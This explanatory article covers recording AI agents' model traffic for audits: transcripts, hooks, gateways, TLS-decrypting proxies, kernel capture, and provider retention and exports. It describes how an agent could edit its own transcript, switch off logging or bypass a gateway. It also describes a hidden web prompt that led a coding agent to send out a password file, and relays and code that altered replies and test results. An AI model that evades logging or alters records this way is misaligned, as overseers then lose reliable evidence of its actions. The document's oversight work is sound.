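# Client-side records of AI agents' traffic with model providers as audit evidence

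## What passes between an agent and a model, and who can record it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose its next step and then takes that step, such as editing a file or sending an email. The model usually runs on systems operated by another company, the provider. The agent program runs on the customer's side, sends requests to the provider over the internet, and acts on the replies. The provider keeps some record of this traffic in its own logs. The customer can also keep a copy of the traffic, called a client-side record, on systems it controls.

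Such a record has three main uses. After an agent deletes a database or leaks a file, investigators can trace the damage back to the model's reply that led to it. A company can check each day what its agents do and whether they follow its rules. And a customer can look for signs that a model other than the one it pays for is answering (model substitution), or that someone has altered the replies in transit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states the general principle of auditability, which is that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. How useful a client-side record is depends on what the traffic contains and who records it.

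### One turn of a coding agent

When a developer asks a coding agent why a test of date-handling code fails, for example, the agent program puts the developer's question into a request to the model. The request also includes system instructions, which tell the model how to behave in general, and definitions of the tools it may call. The model's reply, called a completion, may contain text, reasoning and one or more tool calls, which are structured instructions to run a command, edit a file or use another service.

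The model never executes a tool call itself. In the usual arrangement, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes for its Claude models, the agent program reads the tool call, runs the command on the customer's machine and puts the output in its next request. The model then replies again, perhaps with another tool call. The loop ends when a completion contains no tool call, or when something else stops it, such as a refusal or a length limit.

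Anthropic's interface keeps no conversation in memory between requests, according to Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, so the agent program sends the full history every time. In C# Corner's *Intercepting and Decoding Claude Code API Calls Using MITM Proxy*, a one-sentence question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced an 80-kilobyte request, and requests in a test-fixing task had grown to 130 kilobytes by the fourth. Tool definitions made up most of the content that stayed the same between requests, and each request also included the full text of a project notes file.

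The invented request below is the second in the developer's session, so it already includes one tool result. It uses Anthropic's field names, and other providers have different names for much the same parts.

| Field in the request | Invented value | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `Authorization` (header) | a secret key | The credential, which identifies the account |
| `model` | `example-model-1` | The model that the customer wants |
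| `max_tokens` | 16,000 | A ceiling on the length of the completion, in tokens (fragments of words) |
| `system` | "You are a coding assistant. Never push to the main branch." | System instructions |
| `tools` | `run_command` and `read_file`, each with a description and a list of arguments | Tool definitions |
| `messages`: `text` | "Find out why the date test fails." | The developer's instruction |
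| `messages`: `thinking` | no text, only a `signature` | The reasoning block of the first completion, sent back unchanged |
| `messages`: `tool_use` | `call_01`: `run_command`, "pytest test_dates.py" | A copy of the tool call in the first completion |
| `messages`: `tool_result` | for `call_01`: "1 failed: expected 2026-03-01, got 2026-02-29" | The output of the command |

And the reply:

| Field in the reply | Invented value | What it holds |
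|---|---|---|
| `request-id` (header) | `req_example2` | The provider's identifier for the request |
| `id` | `msg_example2` | The identifier of the completion |
| `model` | `example-model-1` | The name of the model that answered |
| `thinking` | no text, only a `signature` | The model's reasoning, in encrypted form |
| `text` | "The month-end rule looks wrong. I'll read the code." | Text for the developer |
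| `tool_use` | `call_02`: `read_file`, "dates.py" | The next tool call |
| `stop_reason` | `tool_use` | Why the model stopped: it needs a tool result |
| `usage` | 21,480 tokens in, 412 out | The counts behind the bill |

The `request-id` is the most important field to keep. Anthropic's *API overview* describes it as globally unique, and Anthropic asks customers to quote it when they contact support about a request. It can therefore link an entry in the customer's record to the provider's handling of the same call.

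Other fields are less reliable. The sender of the reply supplies the name in its `model` field. The history in `messages` is the agent program's account of what happened. Anthropic's primer notes that earlier replies in this history need not have come from the model and that developers may write synthetic ones. A tool call in the second request's history is therefore weak evidence that the model made it. A copy of the first completion, recorded as it arrived, is much better evidence.

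Anthropic has begun to check part of this history. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its newest models return an error if the system instructions, tools or messages before a reasoning block differ from those that produced it. Anthropic introduced the check to stop others from extracting its models' reasoning, and developers can choose to drop the mismatched blocks and continue, so the check falls well short of guaranteeing that the history is true.

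The model's reasoning is the largest omission from the customer's copy. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw reasoning, though a customer can request a summary written by a different model. By default, recent models return an empty field and a `signature`, an encrypted copy of the reasoning that Anthropic's servers can decrypt but the customer cannot. The Singapore Consensus asks developers to log reasoning traces, including rejected plans, but a customer of these models can log a summary at best. The invented reply above has far more output tokens than its visible words need because the provider bills for reasoning it does not show.

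Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including web search, web fetching and one form of code execution. A single request may trigger several searches before any reply comes back. The reply contains blocks that list what ran and what it returned. The client-side record of those steps therefore contains only the provider's account, with no independent evidence to check it.

### Where the encryption ends

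TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol used for every https address, encrypts the requests and replies. When the agent program connects, the machine at the other end presents a certificate. The program checks that an authority it trusts has vouched for the certificate, and the two machines agree on keys that nobody else has. Someone who intercepts the traffic can see which addresses are in contact, when, and roughly how much data they exchange, but cannot read the content.

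TLS covers only one leg, though, from one machine to the next, and an intermediary in the path splits the route into two. The agent program's encrypted connection ends at the intermediary, which decrypts the request, looks up where it should go, and encrypts it again for a separate connection to the provider. The reply comes back the same way. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the whole exchange therefore exists in plain text inside the intermediary, including the prompts, the tool outputs, any passwords in them, and the tool calls that the agent program is about to run. The intermediary can read all of this without breaking the encryption, which works as designed on both legs.

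The agent program usually accepts the intermediary's certificate because its settings name the intermediary as the endpoint, the address to which it sends requests, so that certificate is the correct one. A company can also run a network proxy that stands in for the provider and presents a certificate the company has made itself. Claude Code trusts the operating system's list of certificate authorities by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, so such a proxy works without further settings once the company has added its own authority to that list.

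A gateway is an intermediary that the customer's own organisation runs for its model traffic. Companies install gateways to keep the provider's key off developers' laptops, attribute usage, cap spending and log every model request. Anthropic also offers a managed setting that stops Claude Code from sending model requests anywhere else. The log is weaker evidence of who made each request, because a gateway identifies callers by a credential. Fluency Security's *The LLM Proxy, and How to Put Your Agents Behind One* points out that a valid credential proves only that somebody holds it. Another system has to establish whether the caller is the developer it belongs to or a script with a copy.

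A relay, which some papers call a router, occupies the same position but belongs to a third party that resells or forwards access to models. Developers use relays to manage keys, cut costs and fall back on another model when one fails (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026). The agent program cannot determine whether a relay has passed on the provider's exact reply or a substitute. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the customer and the model that would expose a change, and that a few relays inserted malicious code.

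### Who can keep a record

At least six parties are in a position to write something down.

| Party | What it can record | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Requests, completions, tool results and its own internal decisions | Anything it fails to write; whatever happened to a reply before it arrived |
| Operating system | Processes started, files changed, connections opened | The content of encrypted traffic; the reason for a command |
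| Gateway | Requests and completions in plain text, with time and credential | Commands as they run; traffic that takes another route |
| Relay | The same as a gateway, for many customers at once | The same |
| Provider | Requests as they arrive, completions as they leave, raw reasoning, tools it runs itself | What the customer's side did with the reply |
| Systems acted on, such as a mail server | The effect: an email delivered, a row deleted | The instruction behind it and, with a shared account, who gave it |

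What each party in fact keeps, and for how long, is another matter, above all in the provider's case.

A copy of the model traffic shows tool results only as the agent program passed them to the model. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. In 14 runs of a coding agent, inserted code changed the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the agent program's own record. The copy of the model traffic therefore contained the false result. A separate process log held the test's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to rewrite. The log raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

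The systems an agent acts on have the opposite problem, because their records can show that an action happened without showing how it came about. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's mail server logs four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's own log lists three. The fourth email certainly went out, but the mail server's log cannot show whether the agent sent it outside its logged path, the agent's log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

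### Three senses of "independent"

People recommend a client-side record because it is independent, and they can mean three things by that.

One advantage of a client-side record is that it is independent of the provider. If a customer suspects that the provider served a cheaper model, or disputes a bill, the provider's own logs are in doubt, and the customer can check them against a copy made elsewhere. Even the transcript, the session file that an agent program writes about its own work, offers some of this independence. It offers less when the provider also wrote the agent program, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, because the provider's code determines what goes into the file, even though the file is on the customer's disk.

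Independence from the agent is a separate matter, and transcripts have none. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the agent program writes the record. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three keep only a log that the running program appends to. Records can be incomplete without any deceit. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply; when a model sent three, the program refused the reply, asked again, and saved neither the reply nor its refusal. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of 28 transcripts in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet each looked complete. The researchers noticed only because they had kept a copy of the traffic outside the program's reach. A gateway can supply the same kind of copy, provided the agent can neither write to the gateway's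 log nor bypass the gateway.

A record can also be judged by its independence from the organisation that deployed the agent. Zhao and colleagues treat both the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, and accept a mail gateway or an authorisation server as an independent witness if another team runs it. That seems right for an internal auditor, but an injured customer or a regulator may be less satisfied, since all those teams answer to the same management. Dai and colleagues state that their design assumes an honest operator. To test for a dishonest one, they retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls and found every one byte-for-byte identical to their own. They did this with only one provider, and where a provider keeps no such copies, their record remains under the operator's control.

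Gateway and provider logs are both independent of the agent, but the company controls the gateway log and the provider controls its own. Which kind of independence matters depends on how the record will be used. For day-to-day oversight, a company mainly needs a record that its agents, and the teams that run them, cannot edit. An incident investigation needs that too, and once outsiders have a stake in the answer, it also needs a copy that the company cannot alter or delete. A customer who suspects model substitution or altered replies needs a record that neither the provider nor a relay controls. The customer's honesty is hardly in question while it is only checking for itself, but once it complains, the provider can answer that the customer edited the file.

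## Choosing where to capture the traffic

A customer can copy an agent's model traffic at five places on its own side: in the files the agent program writes, in reporting code inside the program, at a gateway, at a proxy that decrypts TLS, and in the operating system just before encryption. These capture points differ in how much traffic they reach, how exact a copy they make, and who could tamper with that copy. The customer has fewer options when the agent runs on the provider's servers. Claude Code's hooks also run in sessions that Anthropic hosts, and Anthropic explains how to export telemetry from those sessions. But the customer does not control the machines and otherwise depends on the provider's logs.

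### The agent program's transcripts and hooks

The transcript is the easiest record to get because the agent program writes it without extra software. Claude Code stores each session as a text file in the user's home directory, with one entry per line. Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* shows that subagents, the helper agents that a session starts for part of a task, have their own files in a subfolder. An investigator who copies only the main file misses the subagents' work.

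According to Anthropic, the transcript contains everything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. It can also hold the system instructions, tool definitions and request parameters. However, the agent program writes the transcript itself, so the record can have gaps. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and users can stop it from writing them. Willison (2025), a software developer with 379 MB of transcripts, raised the limit to 99,999 days. The files are plain text protected only by ordinary file permissions, so an agent that runs commands under the developer's account can usually edit its own transcript.

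Hooks can immediately send a second record of the agent's actions off the machine. A hook is a command or web address that the agent program calls at a set moment. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists one that runs before each tool call and others that run after a call succeeds or fails. In the date-test session from the previous section, the hook that runs before each call would receive the exact command and identifiers for the session and the tool call. Hooks also run inside subagents and receive the subagent's identifier. They do not receive the full requests and completions, and most do not receive the model's name, so they can record the agent's actions but not its full traffic with the model provider.

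If a hook fails, perhaps because the log server is down, Claude Code normally carries on with the action, leaving a gap in the log that may go unnoticed. A customer can set a hook so that its failure blocks the action, but then a log server outage stops work. Administrators can also install hooks that users cannot turn off.

### Instrumentation in the application

Instrumentation is code inside a program that reports what the program does as it runs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for these reports, describes each operation, such as a call to a model, in a timed entry called a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set common names for the fields of a model call, so one tool can read reports from many programs. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), adding instrumentation to a Python program that uses OpenAI's library takes one line of code. Community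 libraries cover Anthropic and other providers.

By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out message content because it is often large and sensitive. A default span can record the model requested, the model named in the reply, the completion's identifier, the stop reason and the token counts. A customer can check a bill against these fields but cannot see the model's instructions to the agent. To record content, the customer must opt in, and can either add the messages to the spans or store them elsewhere with a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems where the volume is large or the data is sensitive.

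Even then the copy is not exact. The instrumentation converts each provider's messages into a shared format, may shorten them, and may first run the customer's own code, which can change them. Telemetry systems also commonly keep only a sample of spans to save money, but an audit record needs all of them. The conventions are still in development, so these details may change. Their entry for the fragments of a streamed reply is "TODO", and work on them has moved to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*.

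Claude Code has its own OpenTelemetry export, which also omits content unless the customer turns it on. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a setting, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, that exports the content of requests and successful replies. It records each attempt at a request separately, so retries show up. In its simpler mode, the setting cuts each entry at 60 KB by default and removes the model's reasoning. The one-sentence question to Claude Code in the previous section produced an 80 KB request, so this mode would cut even the first request of a session. The other mode writes complete copies to disk and logs a pointer to them.

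The settings are a weak point. A company can fix the telemetry's destination centrally, but unless it also locks the setting that enables logging, a developer can switch the log off. Anthropic notes that a project's own settings file can do the same, so code downloaded from a stranger could turn off logging for an agent working on it. Programs that Claude Code starts do not inherit its telemetry settings, so if the agent runs a script that makes its own model calls, those calls go unrecorded unless someone has instrumented the script too.

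### A changed base address

An agent program sends most of its traffic to the base address, which is the first part of the endpoint. In Claude Code, the customer changes this address with the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting. The new address can be that of a gateway on a company server or a small proxy on the developer's machine. Either one receives the complete requests and replies and can store them word for word.

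This captures subagents' traffic too. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists headers that identify the session, the subagent that sent a request and, for nested subagents, the agent that started it. A reader can use these headers to separate subagents that worked at the same time, without guessing from the text. An optional header distinguishes the main conversation from side requests, such as those that write session titles, but Claude Code doesn't send it to custom addresses unless the customer turns it on.

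Some traffic bypasses the gateway. Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly to check whether its fast mode is available and whether a web domain is safe to fetch. Other programs on the machine use the gateway only if their own address settings point to it. A developer, or an agent that can edit the settings, may also point a program back at the provider. A firewall that lets only the gateway reach the provider makes these direct connections fail visibly instead of going unrecorded.

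Many gateways change what they forward. They replace the developer's credential with the company's, or translate between two providers' formats. The log should therefore keep each request and reply both as the gateway received it and as the gateway sent it. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether a strange instruction came from the provider or from the company's own gateway.

The gateway must also pass on each piece of a streamed reply immediately, because Claude Code stalls if the gateway waits for the whole reply. During long reasoning, the stream may contain only small "ping" events that keep the connection alive, and removing them can make Claude Code give up on the reply. A recorder should therefore save a separate copy of the stream and pass the original through unchanged.

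A gateway needs a reliable server, because its failure stops every agent behind it, and its store of credentials and conversations makes it a target for attackers. It can also limit other options. For example, Anthropic does not offer its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, for sessions that go through a gateway. But a gateway gives the company a log that developers and their agents cannot edit, although the gateway's administrators can. A proxy on the developer's laptop gives much less protection against such edits.

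### A proxy that decrypts TLS

A decrypting proxy can cover programs whose base address the customer cannot change. LocalAI, an open-source system for running models, includes one, and LocalAI's *MITM proxy for Claude Code / Codex CLI* describes how it works ("MITM" stands for "man in the middle"):

1. The proxy creates its own certificate authority, and the customer installs the authority's certificate on each machine.
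2. A setting called `HTTPS_PROXY` sends a program's encrypted connections through the proxy.
3. When the program asks for the provider's address, the proxy makes a certificate for that address and signs it.
4. The program accepts the certificate, so the proxy can read each request before forwarding it.
5. Connections to addresses that are not on the proxy's list pass through unopened.

LocalAI's proxy mainly removes personal data, whereas llm.log (2026) is built for recording. It runs on the developer's machine and saves full requests and replies in a local database, copying streamed replies as they pass through. Both tools also work with personal subscriptions, because the agent program keeps its own login.

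The proxy misses any program that doesn't use the `HTTPS_PROXY` setting or that started before it was set. It also misses tools that send their requests through their own vendor's servers, such as Cursor Pro and the subscription version of GitHub's Copilot, according to llm.log. Coverage can vary even within one provider. LocalAI scans two types of request and forwards the rest unread, including requests to OpenAI's newer Responses interface, which llm.log can read.

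WebSocket traffic is another likely gap. A WebSocket starts as an ordinary web request and then stays open, carrying messages in both directions. A recorder built to save one reply per request may save the opening request and miss everything after it. Neither tool's documentation mentions WebSocket support, so a customer whose agent uses the protocol should assume that both tools miss this traffic until a test shows otherwise.

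Programs that reject the local certificate at least fail visibly, because they cannot connect. Published advice on how to make them accept it is inconsistent. LocalAI tells users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to set the variable `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`. Inventive HQ says Codex silently ignores this variable, because it is written in a different language from the programs that read it, and needs `CODEX_CA_CERTIFICATE` instead. The network security vendor Cato Networks reports that Claude Code may reject a certificate that the operating system trusts. Claude Code normally accepts such certificates, though Anthropic notes an exception for some installations with older supporting software. Differences between versions could explain the conflicting advice, and a short test on the customer's own machines will show which settings work there.

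The main drawback is having to protect the certificate authority's private key. LocalAI warns that anyone who can read it can forge certificates for any site the proxy could intercept. The proxy's operator can also alter the log or the traffic itself. With a tool like llm.log, the operator is the developer, and an agent with the developer's permissions could change the database too.

### Capture in the operating system

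A program must hold its request in plain text just before encrypting it, and the operating system can copy the text at that point. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It attaches probes to two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. `SSL_write` receives text to encrypt, and `SSL_read` returns decrypted text. The customer needs no certificate and changes nothing in the agent program.

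A second set of probes records processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight follows every process the agent starts, including their child processes, and tries to match each action to the completion that caused it. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a completion, and for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both the action and the completion. In one test, a project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page where a hidden prompt made the agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence in 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed those to a second model, which identified an attack.

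These signals don't seem to establish causes definitively, although Zheng and colleagues say they do. A match in time and wording can be a coincidence, and an agent can write a script and run it an hour later. The record of the actions is better evidence than the links between them. The other capture points lack this record, because they record a command's result only as the agent program reports it.

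The probes slowed Claude Code by 3.4% when it explored a project, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project. These figures come from three runs of each task on one Linux server, with a 2025 version of the program. A bigger drawback is that the probes take skilled work to set up. Many programs have an encryption library built into their own file, or use one with different function names, and each needs its own probe. The captured text may also be in HTTP/2, a format that compresses headers and mixes several exchanges in one connection, so the recorder has to separate them. Only someone with administrator rights can remove the probes, but that includes an agent that has those rights.

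### Which point to choose

| Capture point | What the customer installs | Recorded word for word | What it misses | Who could alter it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Nothing | Messages and tool results, as the program saved them | Anything the program leaves out; subagents, if the reader skips their files; other programs | The developer; the agent | Short retention; secrets in plain text |
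| Hooks | A command or web address in the settings | Tool calls, including those of subagents | Full requests and completions; other programs | The developer, unless administrators manage the hooks; whoever runs the log server | Gaps or stoppages when a hook fails |
| Instrumentation | A code library or a setting | No content by default; with Claude Code's file mode, whole requests and replies | Programs without instrumentation; often the streamed fragments | The developer; the application's authors; whoever runs the log server | Upkeep as the conventions change |
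| Changed base address | One setting, plus a gateway or local proxy | Whole requests and replies, including those of subagents | Programs with other settings; direct calls; WebSocket traffic, unless the gateway supports it | The gateway's administrators | A server that every agent depends on |
| Decrypting proxy | A certificate and a proxy setting | Whole requests and replies to listed addresses | Programs that ignore the proxy or reject the certificate; tools that use their vendor's servers; often WebSocket traffic | The proxy's operator | A private key that can forge certificates |
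| Operating system | Kernel probes | Text before encryption and after decryption, plus processes and files | Programs with unsupported encryption libraries | Anyone with administrator rights | Specialist setup; a few percent of speed |

For a company, the best main record is probably one kept by a gateway on a separate server, because it is exact, covers subagents and is out of the agent's reach. Managed hooks or operating-system capture can add a record of what happened on the machine. An individual who wants to check a provider can start with a local decrypting proxy. After an incident on a machine where nobody had set up capture, the transcript may be the only client-side record, and the investigator should copy it before Claude Code deletes it.

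### Putting a streamed reply back together

Providers usually stream a completion, sending it in small pieces as the model generates it. In Anthropic's format, each piece is an event, a few lines of text followed by a blank line. A network packet can end in the middle of an event, so the recorder joins the bytes in order and then splits them at the blank lines.

The opening event contains the completion's identifier and the model's name. Each block of text, reasoning or tool use then starts with a number and a type, and later events add fragments to the block with that number. Tool call arguments also arrive in fragments, so the call to read `dates.py` in the developer's session might come as `{"path": "da` and then `tes.py"}`. Neither fragment is valid JSON alone, so the recorder must wait for the block to close before it interprets the arguments. The last events contain the stop reason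 and the final token counts and mark the end of the message.

Some streams break off early. According to Anthropic, Claude Code treats a reply without its final events as a dropped connection and sometimes sends the request again. The recorder should save the partial reply and mark it as incomplete. If it keeps only the successful second attempt, an investigator cannot explain the words the developer saw on screen before the connection failed.

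The customer should keep both the raw decrypted bytes and the parsed version. Without the parsed version, answering a question such as "which sessions deleted a file?" means decoding every stream again. But a parser can contain mistakes, and it may drop a type of event that the provider introduced after the parser's release. With the raw bytes, someone can correct the parser and run it again. Proving later that nobody has changed the record also requires the exact bytes, because two programs can write the same parsed message with different spacing.

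### How much space the record takes

Because each request repeats the whole history, a simple log stores the same text many times. Take a session of 40 turns in which the first request has 20,000 tokens and each later one adds 3,000. The requests total:

40 × 20,000 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 800,000 + 2,340,000 = 3,140,000 tokens

In a 40-turn session where the first request has 20,000 tokens and each later request repeats the history and adds 3,000, the requests total 3.14 million tokens, or 12.6 MB at about 4 bytes a token. The last request has 137,000 tokens and contains all the earlier ones, so a customer who stores the repeated history once needs about 0.55 MB, which is 23 times less. The gap widens in longer sessions, and at 80 turns the full log takes 44 MB while the version without repeats takes about 1 MB. A developer who runs ten 40-turn sessions on each of 250 working days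 would produce about 31 GB a year in full, or 1.4 GB without repeats.

To store the history once, the recorder computes each message's fingerprint, a short code that changes if the message changes. It saves each distinct message once and stores every request as a list of fingerprints. It also needs a fingerprint of the whole original request, so anyone can confirm that the rebuilt request matches it byte for byte. Compressing each request separately saves some space but cannot remove the repetition between requests.

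Summarized histories and raw streams complicate the estimate. When a session grows too long, Claude Code replaces the history with a summary, so the last request no longer contains everything and the recorder must keep the older messages too. Raw streams take extra space because an event in Anthropic's format uses about 120 bytes to deliver a five-letter word. If each completion has 1,000 tokens and each event carries one token, the raw replies of the 40-turn session add 4.8 MB, far more than the requests do once repeated content is removed. Compression removes most of the data around each word because it is nearly identical in every event.

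### The minimum fields

A usable record needs enough information to identify each exchange, rebuild it and show where the copy came from.

| Field | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|
| Running number and capture point | Shows gaps, and where someone made the copy |
| Start and end times, with the time zone | Places the exchange among other systems' logs |
| Session, subagent and parent identifiers | Separates agents that work at the same time |
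| Name of the account or key, never the key itself | Links the request to a person or a system |
| Endpoint, and the address behind any gateway | Shows where the request went |
| The provider's request identifier | Links the entry to the provider's log and to support requests |
| The agent program's own request identifier, and the attempt number | Identifies retries and requests that got no answer |
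| Model requested and model named in the reply | Shows an openly declared change of model |
| Raw request, with headers | Preserves the instructions, history and tool results as sent |
| Raw reply, with headers | Preserves the completion as received |
| Parsed text, tool calls, stop reason and token counts | Makes the record searchable and comparable with the bill |
| Outcome: complete, interrupted or error | Prevents a partial reply from passing as a whole one |
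| Versions of the agent program and the recorder | Explains changes in format |
| Fingerprints of the raw request and reply | Lets a later check detect changes |

The agent program's own identifier matters most when a connection fails before the provider answers, because no provider identifier arrives. Recent versions of Claude Code generate their own identifier, and Anthropic notes that it remains available after this kind of failure. The recorder should remove keys and passwords from the saved headers and note that it did so, since the saved copy then differs from the traffic.

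### Testing the capture with a known session

A customer can find most gaps in an hour by running a session whose content it already knows.

1. Put a different random string in the developer's instruction, in a file that the agent reads, in the output of a command and in a task for a subagent.
2. Include a file larger than 100 KB, a command that fails, a reply that the developer interrupts, and a short network failure that forces a retry.
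3. Have the agent start a script that makes its own call to a model, with another random string in the prompt.
4. Search the record for every string, and check that each appears under the right session and subagent.
5. Compare the number of requests and tokens with the provider's usage figures, and explain every difference.
6. Rebuild one streamed reply from its raw bytes and compare it with the parsed version and with the text on the screen.
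7. Turn off the recorder and start another session.

If the subagent's string is missing, the recorder probably copied only the main transcript. A large file that stops partway suggests a size limit. If only the script's string is missing, the script has its own address, telemetry or certificate settings. The seventh step shows whether, when the system fails, the agent stops, someone receives an alert, or the work continues and leaves an unnoticed gap.

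The customer should repeat the test after each update of the agent program or the recorder. Before version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, for example, a developer's own setting could redirect telemetry away from the company's log server even when the company had set the destination centrally.

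## What the provider's logs hold and how customers can get them

The provider logs many of the same requests that a client-side record contains, but much of that log is for the provider's own use and expires within weeks. What a customer can export depends on which product it bought and how its staff signed in. Providers revise their terms every few months, so this section dates each term where the provider gives a date.

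### How long providers keep the traffic

Providers store API traffic for two purposes, which OpenAI calls abuse monitoring and application state. Abuse-monitoring logs help the provider find customers who break its rules. They may contain prompts, replies and the results of automated classifiers that scan traffic for misuse. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, such as a conversation the customer will continue later, and customers can usually retrieve it. Google's *Data logging and sharing* likewise separates logs that belong to the developer from those Google holds only to detect abuse.

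Anthropic states its usual retention rule for API traffic in *How long do you store my organization's data?* and adds special cases in *API and data retention*. Google has separate terms for models on Google Cloud.

| Service | What the provider keeps | How long | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Requests and completions | Up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos models | Requests and completions | 30 days, unless Anthropic expressly agrees otherwise | November 2026 |
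| Anthropic, traffic that a classifier flags | Requests and completions; classifier scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years for the scores | June 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise sessions on users' machines | Transcripts for export | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs | Usually up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API, Responses interface | Replies, unless the request turns storage off | At least 30 days | November 2026 |
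| Google Cloud, "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Undated |
| Google Cloud, after a classifier flags suspicious activity | Prompts | Up to 90 days | Undated |

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a customer cannot count on a three-week-old request still being stored. The replies OpenAI stores are more dependable because it keeps them for at least 30 days.

Google's developer logs include calls to its Interactions interface by default, but they include calls to its Generate Content interface by default only in projects created on or after 26 October 2026. The project's owner can switch this logging on or off at any time. Figures in older articles may be out of date. In late 2024, for example, Willison noted that Google was about to start keeping paid Gemini API traffic for 55 days.

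### Zero data retention

Some customers obtain terms called zero data retention. As of November 2026, Anthropic does not store prompts or replies under these terms after returning the reply, while OpenAI's version keeps customers' content out of the abuse-monitoring logs and overrides any request to store a reply. Each company decides which customers qualify.

These terms protect privacy but usually remove the second record an investigator would want. Anthropic's session export leaves out sessions under zero data retention. If an administrator asks for one by its identifier, the export returns the same "not found" error as for a session that has expired or never existed. After an incident, the customer's copy may be the only evidence of what the model wrote.

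Even so, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and it also retains the classifier results. Some features also require storage. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It does not block these features for customers with zero data retention, so a developer can lose zero-retention coverage just by adding a tool to a request. According to Anthropic, signing in to Claude Code with a personal account has the same effect.

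OpenAI keeps images that its filter flags as possibly showing child sexual abuse. It can also withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models after written notice. Both companies may keep data longer when the law requires it, for example under a court order.

Retention terms can change quickly, as they have for Anthropic's most capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed no models that required retention. On 2 September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company was backing away from such a requirement after complaints from business customers, and that new safeguards would "eventually" allow zero data retention. On 10 November, Anthropic's documentation still required 30 days of retention for both 5.1 models and their 5.2 successors. A customer should therefore save a dated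 copy of the terms with its records.

### What administrators can export

A compliance interface lets a company's security or legal staff download records of how employees used a provider's products. Anthropic's version is called the Compliance API. Anthropic announced on 11 August 2026, in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, that business customers could now export sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code.

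Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains how the export works as of November 2026. Anthropic records each request as it reaches the API and later rebuilds the session from those requests. Anthropic installs nothing on the developer's machine, so an agent that edits its local transcript cannot change Anthropic's copy.

Suppose the developer in the date-test session had signed in with a Claude Enterprise account. An administrator could export the developer's question, the model's text, both tool calls and the output of the failing test, along with the developer's user identifier and the name of the model that wrote each reply. The export would not include the instruction "Never push to the main branch", because Anthropic replaces the system instructions with a marker. The export would also omit tool definitions, reasoning and token counts. An investigator who suspects that the agent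 broke a rule may therefore need the client-side record to see the rule.

The export also shortens or drops some content that a client-side record can keep:

- It cuts each tool input and each text entry in a tool result at 10,000 bytes by default, or at about 1 MiB on request.
- If the user interrupts a reply, the export leaves it out, even though part of it may have appeared on screen.
- It keeps the query for a web search on Anthropic's servers but replaces the results with a placeholder.

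The export includes one check that a customer would find hard to make from a single captured request. Anthropic compares the earlier model replies in each request's history with the replies it captured, and labels those it cannot match as `client_asserted`. An invented reply inserted into the history should carry this label. The label does not prove forgery, because the model may have written the reply before Anthropic started capturing the session.

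Companies need to turn on the Compliance API before an incident, because it does not recover earlier activity. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* (November 2026) also warns that exports include no total count or checksum to show they are complete. Anthropic advises customers to log where each export started and ended, how many records it returned, and the identifier of the last request. New activity can take a few minutes to appear, so a script that requests only sessions since its last run can miss one permanently. Each run should overlap the previous one by a few minutes.

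OpenAI's Compliance API covers its coding agent, Codex. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Governance* listed prompts, responses, users, times, models and token usage among the data that companies can export. *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, so companies that want a longer record have to download them regularly. In December 2025, OpenAI described the log files as immutable, with each covering a set period. Immutability should prevent accidental edits, but OpenAI still controls the originals.

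Neither company's compliance interface exports the content of coding sessions that use an API key, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation and Vaughan's account of Codex in April. The exports therefore omit the content of many automated jobs, and of sessions at companies whose gateways replace each developer's sign-in with a company key. Such a gateway may give a company its best client-side record but leave it without the provider's export of the same sessions.

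Anthropic's export also leaves out Claude Code sessions that reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud company processes the data, so the customer has to look for logs there.

### What each side alone can know

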